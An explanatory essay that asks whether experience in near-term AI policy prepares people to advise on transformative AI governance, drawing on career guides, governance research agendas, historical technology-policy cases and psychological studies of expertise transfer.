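# Does expertise in near-term AI policy carry over to advising on long-term AI governance?

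## What are near-term AI policy and long-term AI governance?

AI policy is the set of laws, technical standards, purchasing rules and voluntary codes through which governments and companies shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Writers on the subject usually divide it into two fields. Near-term AI policy deals with problems that AI systems already cause or are about to cause, such as hiring software that marks down women, a driverless car that hits a cyclist, or a welfare decision that no official can explain. Long-term AI governance deals with the rules, institutions and decisions that people hope will steer transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

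For about a decade, people mainly worried about transformative AI have been advised to work on near-term problems first, learn how governments make policy, earn a reputation, and be ready when far more powerful systems arrive. Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* gave a version of this advice in 2017. Whether the advice is good depends on what carries over from near-term policy to long-term governance, which depends partly on how different the two fields are.

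Much near-term work consists of fitting older policy tools to AI. Liability law determines who pays when a system causes harm. After a driverless car crashes, for example, the owner, the carmaker and the software firm may blame one another. Public bodies can also use procurement, their buying of goods and services, as a policy tool, because an agency can refuse to buy a system whose maker won't let officials test it. Standards are written specifications for how to build, test or document a product. Committees of engineers and company representatives usually write them, and most stay voluntary until a law or contract refers to them. Transparency rules require a company or agency to disclose information, sometimes only that a machine is involved. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) mentions California's B.O.T. Law, which requires AI systems to identify themselves, and the Artificial Intelligence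 Video Interview Act, which regulates the use of AI in job interviews.

Long-term AI governance has fewer settled tools and much larger stakes. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda that helped to define the field, describes the problem as "devising global norms, policies, and institutions" so that advanced AI turns out well. In Dafoe's example, an adviser might have to tell a leading laboratory and several governments what to do after the laboratory concludes that a big push would give it superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months, in areas such as persuasion, cyber-operations or AI research itself. Nobody knows which ability will come first or how to build such a system safely. Dafoe lists the dangers as totalitarian rule that nobody can dislodge, war between great powers, AI systems whose goals conflict with human values, and competition so fierce that everyone in it gives up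 the things they wanted to protect. The tools overlap somewhat with those of near-term policy, as Dafoe's pages on how to avoid or end a race between AI developers include a part on third-party standards and verification.

### Presentists and futurists

The two fields developed around two groups that were often at odds. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) calls them "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to the prospect of radically transformative AI. In Baum's account, the futurists came first. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good warned of machines that would improve themselves and leave human intelligence far behind. When early predictions of human-level machines failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems, and talk of thinking machines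 lost some respectability. The dispute became public in the 2010s, after a technique called deep learning began to produce striking results and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of AI far more able than people. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared such worries to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *The New York Times* that they were a distraction from the discrimination that algorithms were already building into courts and workplaces.

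Baum also looked at motives. Some futurists wanted to build a general intelligence. Others argued on ethical grounds that if future lives count as much as present ones, and there may be vastly more of them, then only AI that could change the whole course of civilization deserves much attention. Presentists distrusted speculation and preferred problems they could examine. They also had an easier time with officials, since politicians and the public tend to care about near-term problems too. This is largely why the career advice sounded sensible. If officials mostly listen to people who talk about today's problems, a newcomer can get a hearing by talking about them too.

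A year later, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, described a similar divide but thought it was partly an illusion. They wrote of two "seemingly separate" communities, one working on immediate challenges such as privacy and algorithmic bias, the other on less certain ones such as AI with broad superhuman capabilities. They argued that each had good reason to take the other's work seriously, because current policies, research directions and collaborations could affect long-term outcomes, and people working on present problems could use the other community's forecasting and contingency planning.

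Neither plea for peace had much visible effect. In spring 2023, two open letters warned of the existential risk from AI, and Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, describe members of the "AI ethics" community as outraged by the attention this risk received. By then, "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were the usual names for the two camps. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, looked for equal hostility on both sides but found that the calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from ethicists. Häggström openly sympathizes with the safety camp.

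In the research literature, though, open hostility is rare, and the two sides mostly ignore each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from both sides and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other side's positions and how far it combined the two sides' concerns. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Just 32 papers attacked the other side outright, and 59 made a serious attempt to combine the two sides' concerns. A paper on making image classifiers robust counts as disengaged even though it has no particular reason to discuss the ethics literature. The 95.4% figure is therefore good evidence that few researchers engage with the other side's work, but weaker evidence that they couldn't.

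### Four differences under one name

The best-known objection to the split is that it isn't one split. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went through the definitions then in use and found that people who said "near-term" and "long-term" were running together four separate questions:

- **Capabilities:** does the work concern current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
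- **Impacts:** does it concern effects on society now, or effects much further in the future?
- **Certainty:** are the problems well understood or speculative?
- **Extremity:** does the work take in harms of every size, or mainly the very largest?

An issue can be near-term or long-term in different senses, each a matter of degree, and these need not agree. Brundage's definitions show how mixing the senses causes confusion. Brundage defined short-term issues by time, as those society is grappling with today, but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. Automated surveillance could easily be both short-term and long-term under these definitions.

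Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of injustice that current algorithms perpetuate. Suppose lenders and courts rely for years on scoring software that is harder on poor neighbourhoods. The simple split classes this case as "near-term" because the software's capabilities are ordinary. But its impacts could be long-term. If people who lose out on loans and jobs pass the disadvantage to their children, the consequences could last for generations and be very hard to reverse. A research community that divides its work into near-term and long-term is likely to study the software's error rates and neglect the lasting inequality.

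Conflating the four questions also makes people misidentify what they disagree about. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey suggesting that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not assume it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important and tractable the problem was at the time, which a survey about dates does not measure.

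The four dimensions are more useful than the two labels for anyone thinking about careers, because they give some idea of how much an adviser's work would change. A specialist who moves from testing hiring software for bias to testing the newest general-purpose models has to learn a different technology, but still works on observable behaviour. Moving from hiring software to treaties on systems that nobody has built yet would change the specialist's position on all four dimensions. Experience is unlikely to help equally in both cases.

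### The distinction in late 2026

The label "long-term" made sense when most people who used it expected transformative AI to take a long time. Häggström points out that even in 2020 and 2021, estimates of its arrival tended to be decades away; the most ambitious analysis of that period, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, gave a median of three decades. By 2024 many estimates were in single-digit years, and Häggström proposed dropping the terminology because calling something "long-term" confuses people when leading experts think it may happen this decade.

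The US government has since changed its own terminology. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order "to replace the term" artificial intelligence with "Super Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that the new term applies to official documents and communications. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. American officials now use Bostrom's word for a hypothetical machine far beyond human ability to cover existing systems, such as the chatbot on a tax agency's website.

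The renaming makes little difference to the underlying questions, but it fits a real change. Officials now routinely deal with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. On the capabilities dimension, much of what people called "long-term" in 2018 has arrived, but the old differences remain on the other dimensions. An official who asks how to test a model due for release next month needs an answer about something that exists, while one who asks what happens to the balance of power if one country's AI starts improving itself still needs a judgment about an extreme outcome under deep uncertainty. "Long-term AI governance" is still the name of a body of work, although much of its subject matter is no longer far off.

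### What might carry over

Transfer is psychologists' term for applying skill or knowledge gained in one domain to another. The claim that working in near-term AI policy prepares people for long-term governance combines three claims about transfer, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that knowledge carries over: people who have worked on near-term policy give better advice about transformative AI than they would have given otherwise. The best evidence would compare the advice of people with and without that background, matched for ability and years of work, and check it against what later happened. Without the matching, successful careers would be weak evidence, because able people tend to do well at both jobs. Research on how experts in other professions cope with unfamiliar problems is indirect evidence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's comparison of the AI ethics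 and AI safety literatures gives some reason for caution. Researchers in both fields worry about inadequate governance, but in ethics papers governance is mostly a way to assign liability and keep someone accountable, while in safety papers it is more about keeping systems technically robust and reliable. Someone who knows one literature well could therefore misunderstand much of the other.

Another possibility is that credibility carries over. An adviser has credibility when a decision-maker believes the adviser is competent and honest on the matter in question. The relevant evidence is whom ministers, legislators and company boards consult about frontier AI, and whether they chose those people because of their near-term record. An experiment could show officials the same memo attributed to people with different backgrounds. Credibility can also carry over without knowledge. An official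 may trust a respected procurement lawyer on a question about model training that the lawyer does not understand, which is worse for the official than having no adviser.

Another claim is that the people an adviser meets through near-term work will still take the adviser's calls when the subject is transformative AI, and will still be in a position to act. Testing this would require following officials and advisers over time to see how many of those relationships survive elections, reorganizations and job changes. The closest available data are about researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. About 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two fields.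 This suggests contacts made in one field seldom lead to the other. Yet 51% of authors with at least two papers had published work that matched keywords from both fields, so researchers seem to work on both subjects more readily than they collaborate across them. Co-authors are also a rough stand-in for the civil servants and legislative staff whom a policy adviser needs to know.

All three claims are about people, and evidence about policy tools is easily mistaken for evidence about them. Baum discussed the two separately. He expected near-term policymaking to build people's competence for later, and noted that legal scholars had begun to learn the technical details of AI because of questions about robots, driverless cars and autonomous weapons. This expectation was reasonable, but Baum did not test whether those scholars went on to give good advice about anything else. He also thought that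 some policy tools, such as broadly worded rules and permanent institutions, could stay useful as the technology changed. Stix and Maas make a more modest case that existing regulation often supplies the "second-best tools" for a new AI problem, and that using these can still be better than waiting for purpose-built ones.

Whether a near-term rule carries over to long-term governance is a separate question from whether its drafter's expertise does, and the two need different evidence. Comparing an old disclosure statute with a new one can show whether the rule carried over, but judging whether the person who drafted the old statute has anything useful to say about the new one requires looking at that person's later work. A lawyer might spend five years on driverless-car liability and find that the doctrine fits general-purpose models badly, yet still be the only person involved who knows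 how to get a clause through committee. Conversely, a standard for testing medical software might suit frontier models almost unchanged, but because anyone can download it, the people who spent years writing it would have less of an advantage than they might have hoped.

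## Why would near-term work prepare someone to advise on transformative AI?

The argument for starting with present-day issues has four steps. First, nobody can yet tell which policies toward transformative AI would be right. Second, the big decisions will come quickly, and the people making them will turn to advisers they already know. Third, those advisers will rely mostly on their competence, standing and contacts, not on reports written years earlier. Fourth, near-term AI policy is a good place to acquire all three. Writers on AI careers have argued at length for the first three steps but rather briefly for the fourth, which matters most to someone choosing a job.

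In 2017, Brundage wrote that short-term AI policy work was less likely to have a large effect because more people were already doing it, but that for many it would be a necessary or useful step toward the skill and credibility that more pressing questions required. Brundage estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work dealt with highly capable future systems, so an extra person would contribute more on the long-term side, although most of the jobs were on the short-term side. Brundage also thought that much of what policymakers know never gets into books, such as which policy levers to use and which ideas have no chance, and that people learn it only by working in or around governments and companies.

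In 2016, the Obama White House claimed that the government should do the same things today whatever its time horizon, which Brundage thought was "worth critically evaluating". At one of the White House's AI conferences that year, Oren Etzioni argued that there was ample time to deal with long-term concerns later. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, pointed out that people would also have to solve the near-term issues on the programme for artificial general intelligence. This overlap is some reason to expect knowledge to carry over, though researchers in AI ethics and AI safety already want different things from governance.

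Brundage wrote the 2017 guide for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The nonprofit now marks the guide as probably out of date but has kept the idea that near-term work is useful preparation. According to its *Working in US AI policy* (2019), people who work on near-term issues can build trust, expertise, influence and relationships before they face the harder ones.

### Did anyone know which policies to push for?

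Muehlhauser (2021), in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, explained why it wasn't obvious which policies people worried about transformative AI should argue for. (Longtermists think that effects on the far future matter a great deal morally to what we should do now.) Muehlhauser led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and had spent hundreds of hours discussing with other experienced people which intermediate goals to pursue. They agreed on very little, and disagreed even on whether faster or slower AI progress would make a catastrophe less likely.

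Muehlhauser suggested spending years in dedicated service building credibility, "both deserved and perceived", and using it once the direction became clearer. People in the field had made similar arguments since at least 2017. They thought most newcomers, however talented, could do little directly until a few researchers had worked out what to ask governments for, so newcomers should get into positions of influence in the meantime. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023), which went to 229 people with knowledge of the field and received 107 replies, was motivated by the view that limited strategic clarity was still a key bottleneck.

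Uncertainty is a good reason to keep one's options open, but it doesn't favour AI bias over pandemic preparedness as a field to work in meanwhile. Muehlhauser did have a view about where to work. He thought there might be an "AI crunch time", a period of one to 20 years when people make the most important decisions. He expected many of those decisions to fall to technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, to AI companies with very large computing resources, and perhaps to a few chip companies. If that is right, near-term jobs differ a lot in value, since a specialist in chip export controls would meet many more of these people at work than a specialist in hiring software would.

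Some people now reject the starting point. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay whose author runs a think tank, argues that people already know enough to act. One of its examples is screening orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from buying the makings of a dangerous pathogen. Experts have recommended screening for years and the American government's AI plan mentioned it, yet it is still not mandatory. *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025) similarly argues that abstract research was vital for building the field, but that this job is largely done. It puts the current ratio at about three researchers for every advocate and argues that advocates should outnumber researchers.

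People who do advocacy wrote both works, and the 2026 essay's author tells readers to discount its arguments accordingly. The DNA example still shows that a lack of political will can keep basic precautions from being adopted. But it doesn't settle the questions on which Muehlhauser found no agreement, and the essay's author concedes that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence robustly. So an adviser can be fairly sure about some basic precautions and still have little idea what a treaty should contain.

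The essay also describes how the credibility strategy can go wrong. In its author's experience, nearly all the think tanks whose staff talk freely about existential risk in private obscure the subject in public. In one case, about ten organizations, most of which had signed a call for international "red lines" on AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. They named no specific risk because they didn't want to put officials off. That may have been sensible for that audience, but someone who spends ten years protecting a reputation by avoiding the subject may find it hard to raise when they need to.

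### Being there before the window opens

A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that policy can change. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* (2025) gives several examples. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, a month and a half after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It passed new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel set in Chicago's slaughterhouses. People who start learning a subject when the window opens are usually too late, so the guide advises building expertise and connections beforehand.

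The 80,000 Hours guide's best example of an adviser's career comes from COVID-19, when long-time biosecurity specialists very quickly became trusted advisers on major decisions. This is good evidence that preparation helps, but weaker evidence for working on near-term AI issues, because those specialists had prepared for the kind of crisis that arrived. The closest equivalent in AI would be someone who had spent years working on the dangers of highly capable models before officials suddenly asked for their advice. The example would better support the near-term route if the biosecurity specialists had first built their reputations on smaller outbreaks or hospital infections, but the guide does not cover their earlier work.

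Becoming an influential adviser also takes a good deal of luck, as 80,000 Hours acknowledged in its 2019 guide. An adviser has to be in the right part of government when it takes up the issue, and nobody knows in advance which part that will be. Promotion is slow, and taking a political post under one party can rule a person out under the other. 80,000 Hours put a typical entrant's chance of reaching a senior role at about 10%, so 200 people would have to start on this path to supply 20 senior officials who understand advanced AI. It expected the median person on the path to have little social impact. The case for the path therefore rests mostly on the benefit to the field rather than on each person's prospects, since the field can gain from having 200 people prepare even though most of them will never advise anyone important.

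80,000 Hours has since moved away from recommending near-term AI policy in particular. In 2025 it told readers to put general career capital first, meaning knowledge, networks and credentials that are useful in many jobs. An intern in Congress will probably spend much of the time answering phones, but may still gain more career capital than in an AI-focused post with fewer contacts and less prestige. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026) also favors career capital over specialization, but suggests getting experience with policy tools that matter for AI, such as research funding and export controls. It advises people who expect the key decisions within three to five years to move to AI sooner.

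If answering phones in a congressional office is as good a start as a job in algorithmic fairness, then people mainly gain familiarity with government from either one. That is still a reason to work in policy early, but it leaves much less reason to choose present-day AI problems in particular.

### Dafoe's asset-decision model

Dafoe gave the most careful version of the argument in a 2020 essay on how AI governance research could do good. In the essay's simple two-stage model, research produces assets that later help people make decisions that matter a great deal for how AI turns out. Those people might be AI researchers, activists, company heads, generals, diplomats or heads of state. Some assets can be written down, such as a technical solution or a strategic insight. Others are a shared sense of the risks, a more cooperative outlook, competent and well-motivated advisers, and the credibility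 and connections that get those advisers a hearing.

Dafoe then contrasts two ways of valuing research. On the product model, a project's value is the value of its written answer. This suits a well-defined problem such as developing a COVID-19 vaccine, where the goal is a usable vaccine. On the field-building model, most of the value lies in how doing the research affects people. Suppose a researcher spends a year on how a government agency should audit hiring software. On this model, the value includes the resulting report, but also what the researcher learned about audits, the officials who now know the researcher's name, the authority that comes with publication, and the junior colleague who learned to do this kind of research by helping.

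Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from assets other than the written product. For technical work on AI safety, Dafoe put the written product's share higher, but still below half. These estimates are one person's judgments, not derived from data. Dafoe also thought the written product becomes more valuable as a governance problem becomes clearer and more urgent. The extreme case is drafting a constitution for an important new institution, though even there Dafoe thought the drafters' tacit knowledge would be critical. Officials now deal with frontier AI routinely and need workable rules for it, so the written product's share of the value has presumably risen since 2020.

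The 80% figure supports near-term work only to the extent that the competence, standing and contacts such work builds carry over to transformative AI, and Dafoe did not estimate what fraction does. Suppose a long-term project is worth 100 units, with 20 from the report and 80 from these other assets. A near-term project that builds the same assets, but whose report has no bearing on transformative AI, is worth 80 if they all carry over. If only a quarter of them do, it is worth 20, the same as the long-term report alone.

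Dafoe's other reason for investing in people is that plans become outdated. Dafoe gives the example of a future in which military competition over AI threatens everyone and governments want some form of international control. This future has too many versions to plan for, depending on the strength of governments, the nature of the risk, how people perceive it, and which parts of the technology anyone can control. Any blueprint drawn up many years ahead is, in Dafoe's words, "almost guaranteed to fail". But trying to draw one up is worthwhile, because the people who try will understand the problem better and can adapt what they know when a real situation arises. Dafoe reports learning a great deal this way that would be hard to write down.

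This seems to conflict with the demand for written solutions and the complaint that the field has too many researchers, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* warns that "most likely, no one will read your 50-page paper". Like Dafoe, it holds that what ultimately matters is who talks to the decision-maker. The two differ over whether writing papers is a good way to become that person.

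Dafoe concluded that the field needs a diversified portfolio of "adaptable expertise", with experts on a wide range of global issues who can adapt their knowledge to the problem at hand and who have trusted access to people in power. He wanted the field to resemble a metropolis with dense connections to computer science, social science and policymaking, not an isolated island. People working on antitrust or autonomous weapons would clearly belong in such a field, especially if existing institutions shape the outcome, as they do on two of the three views of AI development that Dafoe sketched.

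But this is an argument for breadth across a community. It is weaker than the claim that working on one present-day issue will give a particular person adaptable expertise. Dafoe's argument is compatible with recruiting people who are already experts in arms control or intelligence and teaching them about AI, and one of the field's largest early investments funded roughly that.

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy granted $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The reasoning in Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* closely matches Dafoe's model. Open Philanthropy thought that demands for government action would probably grow in ways nobody could foresee in detail, so it was worth funding good advice over the long run and training people for key policy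 jobs. It admitted that the grant might be premature because the risks and benefits of advanced AI were so poorly understood.

CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Before funding CSET, Open Philanthropy asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking about Matheny and concluded that they found him credible. The founding team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese science, a scholar of cybersecurity, a former chief judge of the military appeals court and a former Pentagon official who had worked on arms control. One member, Helen Toner, had advised policymakers on AI for Open Philanthropy itself, but most of the others had gained their standing in national security. Open Philanthropy had funded people who were already credible to the audience it cared about, which is quicker than building credibility through work on today's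 AI problems.

### What a divided field loses

Stix and Maas offer a separate reason to work on present-day issues, one that has less to do with what an individual learns. They think experts influence policy more when they act together, and that near-term and long-term groups damage each other's legitimacy when they compete for officials' attention as if only one of them could have it. If the groups quarrel in public, officials may see them as interest groups, whose advice they can weigh against each other or ignore, rather than as experts with a shared agenda.

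Stix and Maas also thought time was short. AI policy was new in 2021, so people could still influence how officials framed the problems and which policy tools they chose. Later, interests and public perceptions would become harder to change. Better-organized groups might also establish their own framing first, and Stix and Maas noted that talk of an AI "arms race" was already spreading. They proposed that the two sides cooperate on particular policies while continuing to disagree about the reasons. For instance, someone worried about extinction and someone worried about unfair visa decisions could both support a rule that lets outsiders inspect an algorithm.

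One objection is that future AI systems may differ so much from present ones, or arrive in such a changed political setting, that nothing agreed today will apply. Stix and Maas answer that few people hold this view very deeply and that current research may keep its value for longer than sceptics think. The first point has little bearing on whether the objection is correct, so their answer depends mainly on the second, which they present only as plausible. Their argument also gives long-term specialists a reason to cooperate with near-term specialists, but no reason to become near-term specialists first.

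### Where did earlier advisers come from?

Dafoe, Stix and Maas all draw on the history of other technologies. None of them asked how the advisers in these cases had prepared, but the cases give some indication.

Dafoe discusses the 1946 attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early on that avoiding an arms race would require global control. But by 1946, success depended on things neither man could have foreseen, including bargaining over Eastern Europe, espionage, the rules of the new UN Security Council and the quirks of a few powerful men. The most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, proposed that an international authority own and run the dangerous parts of nuclear work, from the uranium mines onward, so that no country would do them alone. President Truman then chose the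 financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch added a demand for punishments that no great power could veto, and Dafoe thinks he distorted the plan and argued for it poorly. The Soviet Union would not accept the proposal.

Dafoe thinks the report would not have existed without the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and J. Robert Oppenheimer. Bush had run American wartime science and Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, so their technical standing earned them a role. David Lilienthal had instead headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public corporation that built dams and sold electricity. He had to learn the physics from Oppenheimer, but his experience running a large public enterprise was plausibly useful for designing an authority that would own mines and factories. His example gives some support to Dafoe's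 case for broad, adaptable competence, though Lilienthal's earlier work had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

Baruch had the longest record of public service of any of them. He had directed the mobilization of American industry in the First World War and had advised presidents since, and senators trusted him. His credibility carried over to nuclear weapons far better than his knowledge did. Technical standing didn't guarantee good advice either. General Leslie Groves, who had led the bomb project, almost stopped the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Because he controlled the information, he was also able to help convince officials, wrongly, that the American monopoly would last a long time.

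The 1946 case can't show whether working on smaller nuclear problems prepares people for larger ones, because there had been almost no nuclear policy to practise on. Much the same is true of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. It raised fears of new infectious diseases in the 1970s, and in 1975 scientists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California and set shared safety standards. Stix and Maas present this as a success for cooperation, because the open discussion stimulated public interest and gave policymakers a solid basis for their work. The leading figures were mostly working molecular biologists. Paul Berg, the main organizer, had put off an experiment of this kind in his own laboratory. They had authority because they could do the experiments and could also choose to stop. Few advisers on AI are in that position unless they work for a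 company that builds frontier models, and 80,000 Hours recommended a policy job at a leading AI company over a similarly senior one in Washington.

Technical standing helped much less in the dispute over nanotechnology. Eric Drexler, an engineer, had popularized the idea of tiny machines that could build things molecule by molecule. Richard Smalley, a chemist with a Nobel Prize, thought such machines were impossible. Their public exchange in 2003 left people with a caricature of the field. Stix and Maas think its members missed a chance to get politicians engaged in developing the technology responsibly, though they say only that the division may have contributed to this. Even so, the case suggests that scientific standing alone doesn't make someone effective in policy, and that experts need some practice at disagreeing in front of officials. Near-term policy work could provide that practice,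 but so could most other work in government.

The most encouraging of the four cases is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. During the 1950s and 1960s, according to Stix and Maas, technical and social scientists opposed to missile defence formed a community that largely agreed on concrete goals. They maintained links with American policymakers and Soviet scientists, and they changed how important officials thought about deterrence.

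Stix and Maas do not trace the careers of individual members, but at least one prominent scientist moved from a smaller problem to a larger one. Hans Bethe led theoretical physics at Los Alamos during the war, advised the US government on a nuclear test ban in the late 1950s, and in 1968 published a widely read argument against missile defence with the physicist Richard Garwin. The test ban was a narrower question than the whole balance of deterrence, and working on it gave Bethe years of practice with officials. But the two questions also involved the same weapons, the same two governments and much of the same physics, for which he was already famous. His closest counterpart in AI would be a researcher who tests today's frontier models and later advises on a treaty to limit their successors.

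## What does research on expertise say about carrying skill into a new domain?

When Hans Bethe moved from the nuclear test ban to missile defence, most of what he knew still applied. Psychologists call this near transfer, which means using a skill on a task much like the one where a person learned it. More than a century of experiments suggests that far transfer, where the two tasks have little in common, is rare. An adviser who moves from near-term AI policy to transformative AI probably needs both, so it matters which parts of the new job are similar to the old one.

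Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth began this research in 1901, when many teachers believed that studying Latin or geometry strengthened the mind in general. They had people practise estimating the areas of paper rectangles, then tested them on other shapes and larger sizes. People got much better at estimating the rectangles they had practised on but improved much less on the other shapes and sizes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements.

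Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have pooled many studies of whether mental training makes people better at unrelated things. In their 2016 meta-analysis, children who took chess lessons gained about a third of a standard deviation over other children in subjects such as mathematics and reading. But hardly any of the studies had given the comparison group another new activity, so the novelty of the lessons could explain the gain. In 2019 Sala, Gobet and colleagues combined meta-analyses of several kinds of training, including chess, music, video games and working-memory exercises. Working-memory exercises improved performance on other memory tasks, but the average effect of training on more distant skills was zero after the researchers corrected for placebo effects and for journals' preference for positive results.

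None of these trainees was a professional changing jobs, and chess has much less in common with reading than drafting one statute has with drafting another. The results count against the idea that policy work improves judgment in general, but they give no reason to doubt that someone who has learned to get a clause through committee can do it again.

In 2002 Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci tried to define what makes transfer near or far, using nine dimensions. Three describe what a person carries over, including whether it is a fixed procedure or a general principle, and whether the person has to notice unprompted that it applies. The other six describe how the circumstances change: subject matter, physical setting, time elapsed, purpose, social setting, and format, such as speech or writing. For someone who audits welfare software for eight years and then has to advise a minister on a model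 that may be able to automate AI research, the subject and purpose change a great deal, but the work still consists of memos and meetings with officials.

People can fail to notice that a skill they already have applies to a new problem. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, describes a 1980 experiment in which Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave people a medical puzzle and a military puzzle with the same underlying solution. In the medical puzzle, a doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays that would also damage the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Similarly, a general can capture a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down different roads. People who had solved one puzzle often failed on the other because they didn't see the similarity. When the experimenters told them that the earlier puzzle would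 help, most of them solved it.

Experts seem to need such hints less often. Schraagen (1990), in *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise*, cites research in which experts spontaneously applied an old solution to a problem that looked quite different. They could do this because they remembered the structure of problems as well as their surface details, while novices remembered only the surface details.

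People can also carry a skill over to a problem where it doesn't apply. Researchers once included this question among ordinary arithmetic problems: there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, so how old is the captain? Ballantyne reports that about three quarters of the middle-school pupils gave a number. One explained that 36 was an easy answer because he only had to add.

### Raising Soviet crop yields

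In 1983, the psychologist James Voss and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to an adviser changing fields. They asked people to imagine that they headed the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and had to raise crop productivity, which had been low for several years. Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, describe the four groups who took part: political scientists who specialized in the Soviet Union; political scientists who specialized in other regions, such as Latin America; chemists from a university faculty; and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

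Both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what kind of problem they had, then proposed a few abstract solutions. The chemists and undergraduates spent little time on this and proposed many concrete fixes. But only the Soviet specialists backed their proposals with long chains of argument. For example, one might propose more fertilizer, then consider whether the factories could make it, whether the railways could deliver it in time for planting, and whether farm managers had any reason to use it. The Latin America specialists gave short arguments, as did the chemists and undergraduates.

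The Latin America specialists are the closest match to an adviser who moves from near-term policy to transformative AI. They kept their way of framing a policy problem but not their ability to trace a proposal's consequences. The chemists' scientific training gave them no visible advantage over undergraduates, which is a reason not to expect a brilliant AI researcher to be good at policy. Schunn and Anderson point out that the chemists may have had the right skills but lacked the background knowledge to use them, though that would not make their advice more useful to a minister.

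The study measured how people reasoned, and nobody could check whether any of the plans would have grown more wheat. Schraagen (1989), in *How do experts solve unfamiliar problems*, scored people's answers to a simpler problem. Five experienced experimenters and six novices were asked to design a test of whether people can tell brands of cola apart by taste. None of the experienced group had worked on taste. Each person got a point for every feature they mentioned from a list of 71 features of a good design. The experienced group averaged about 17 points and the novices about 8, but a psychologist with a doctorate and at least ten years of experience scored 12, no better than the best two novices.

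Counting a design's features doesn't show whether the design is any good. The later, fuller study, *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design* (Schraagen, 1993), also included specialists in the psychology of the senses. Experimenters from other areas still broke the problem into parts and took them in a sensible order, but their designs were considerably worse than the specialists'. According to Schunn and Anderson, specialists who rated the designs found the outsiders' perfectly logical but unlikely to work, for various practical reasons.

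A memo from an able outsider will probably be well organized and contain sensible questions, but it may fail because it misses a practical detail that only an insider would spot. This is a problem for the official who reads it, because the organization is much easier to see than the missing detail.

Schunn and Anderson's own experiment was more encouraging. Participants designed experiments to find out why people remember material better when study sessions are spaced out, and a computer simulated the results. Four were memory researchers, six were social or developmental psychologists, and 30 were undergraduates. The two groups of psychologists had published similar amounts, but the memory researchers averaged 20 publications on memory and the others 1.5. Both groups used many general skills in designing and interpreting experiments, and bright undergraduates lacked many of them. So training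 in one area can teach habits that are useful in another and that intelligence alone doesn't supply.

This study compared ten academics, all from one discipline, on a task that suited their training. They could also see the results of each experiment before designing the next, which people in the Soviet and cola studies could not. Schunn and Anderson suggest that the outsiders in the cola study might have designed much better experiments with a little feedback.

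Other research also finds that performance declines gradually with distance from an expert's specialty. Samuel Wineburg gave historians and high-school students conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, the first fight of the American Revolution. As Ballantyne recounts, specialists in American history did best, followed by historians of other places and periods, then the students. All the historians, whatever their specialty, asked who had written each document and why. In an earlier survey of the research, *Review of Problem-Solving Skills*, Baird (1983) concluded that similar skills recur across fields but depend on mastery of the field in question.

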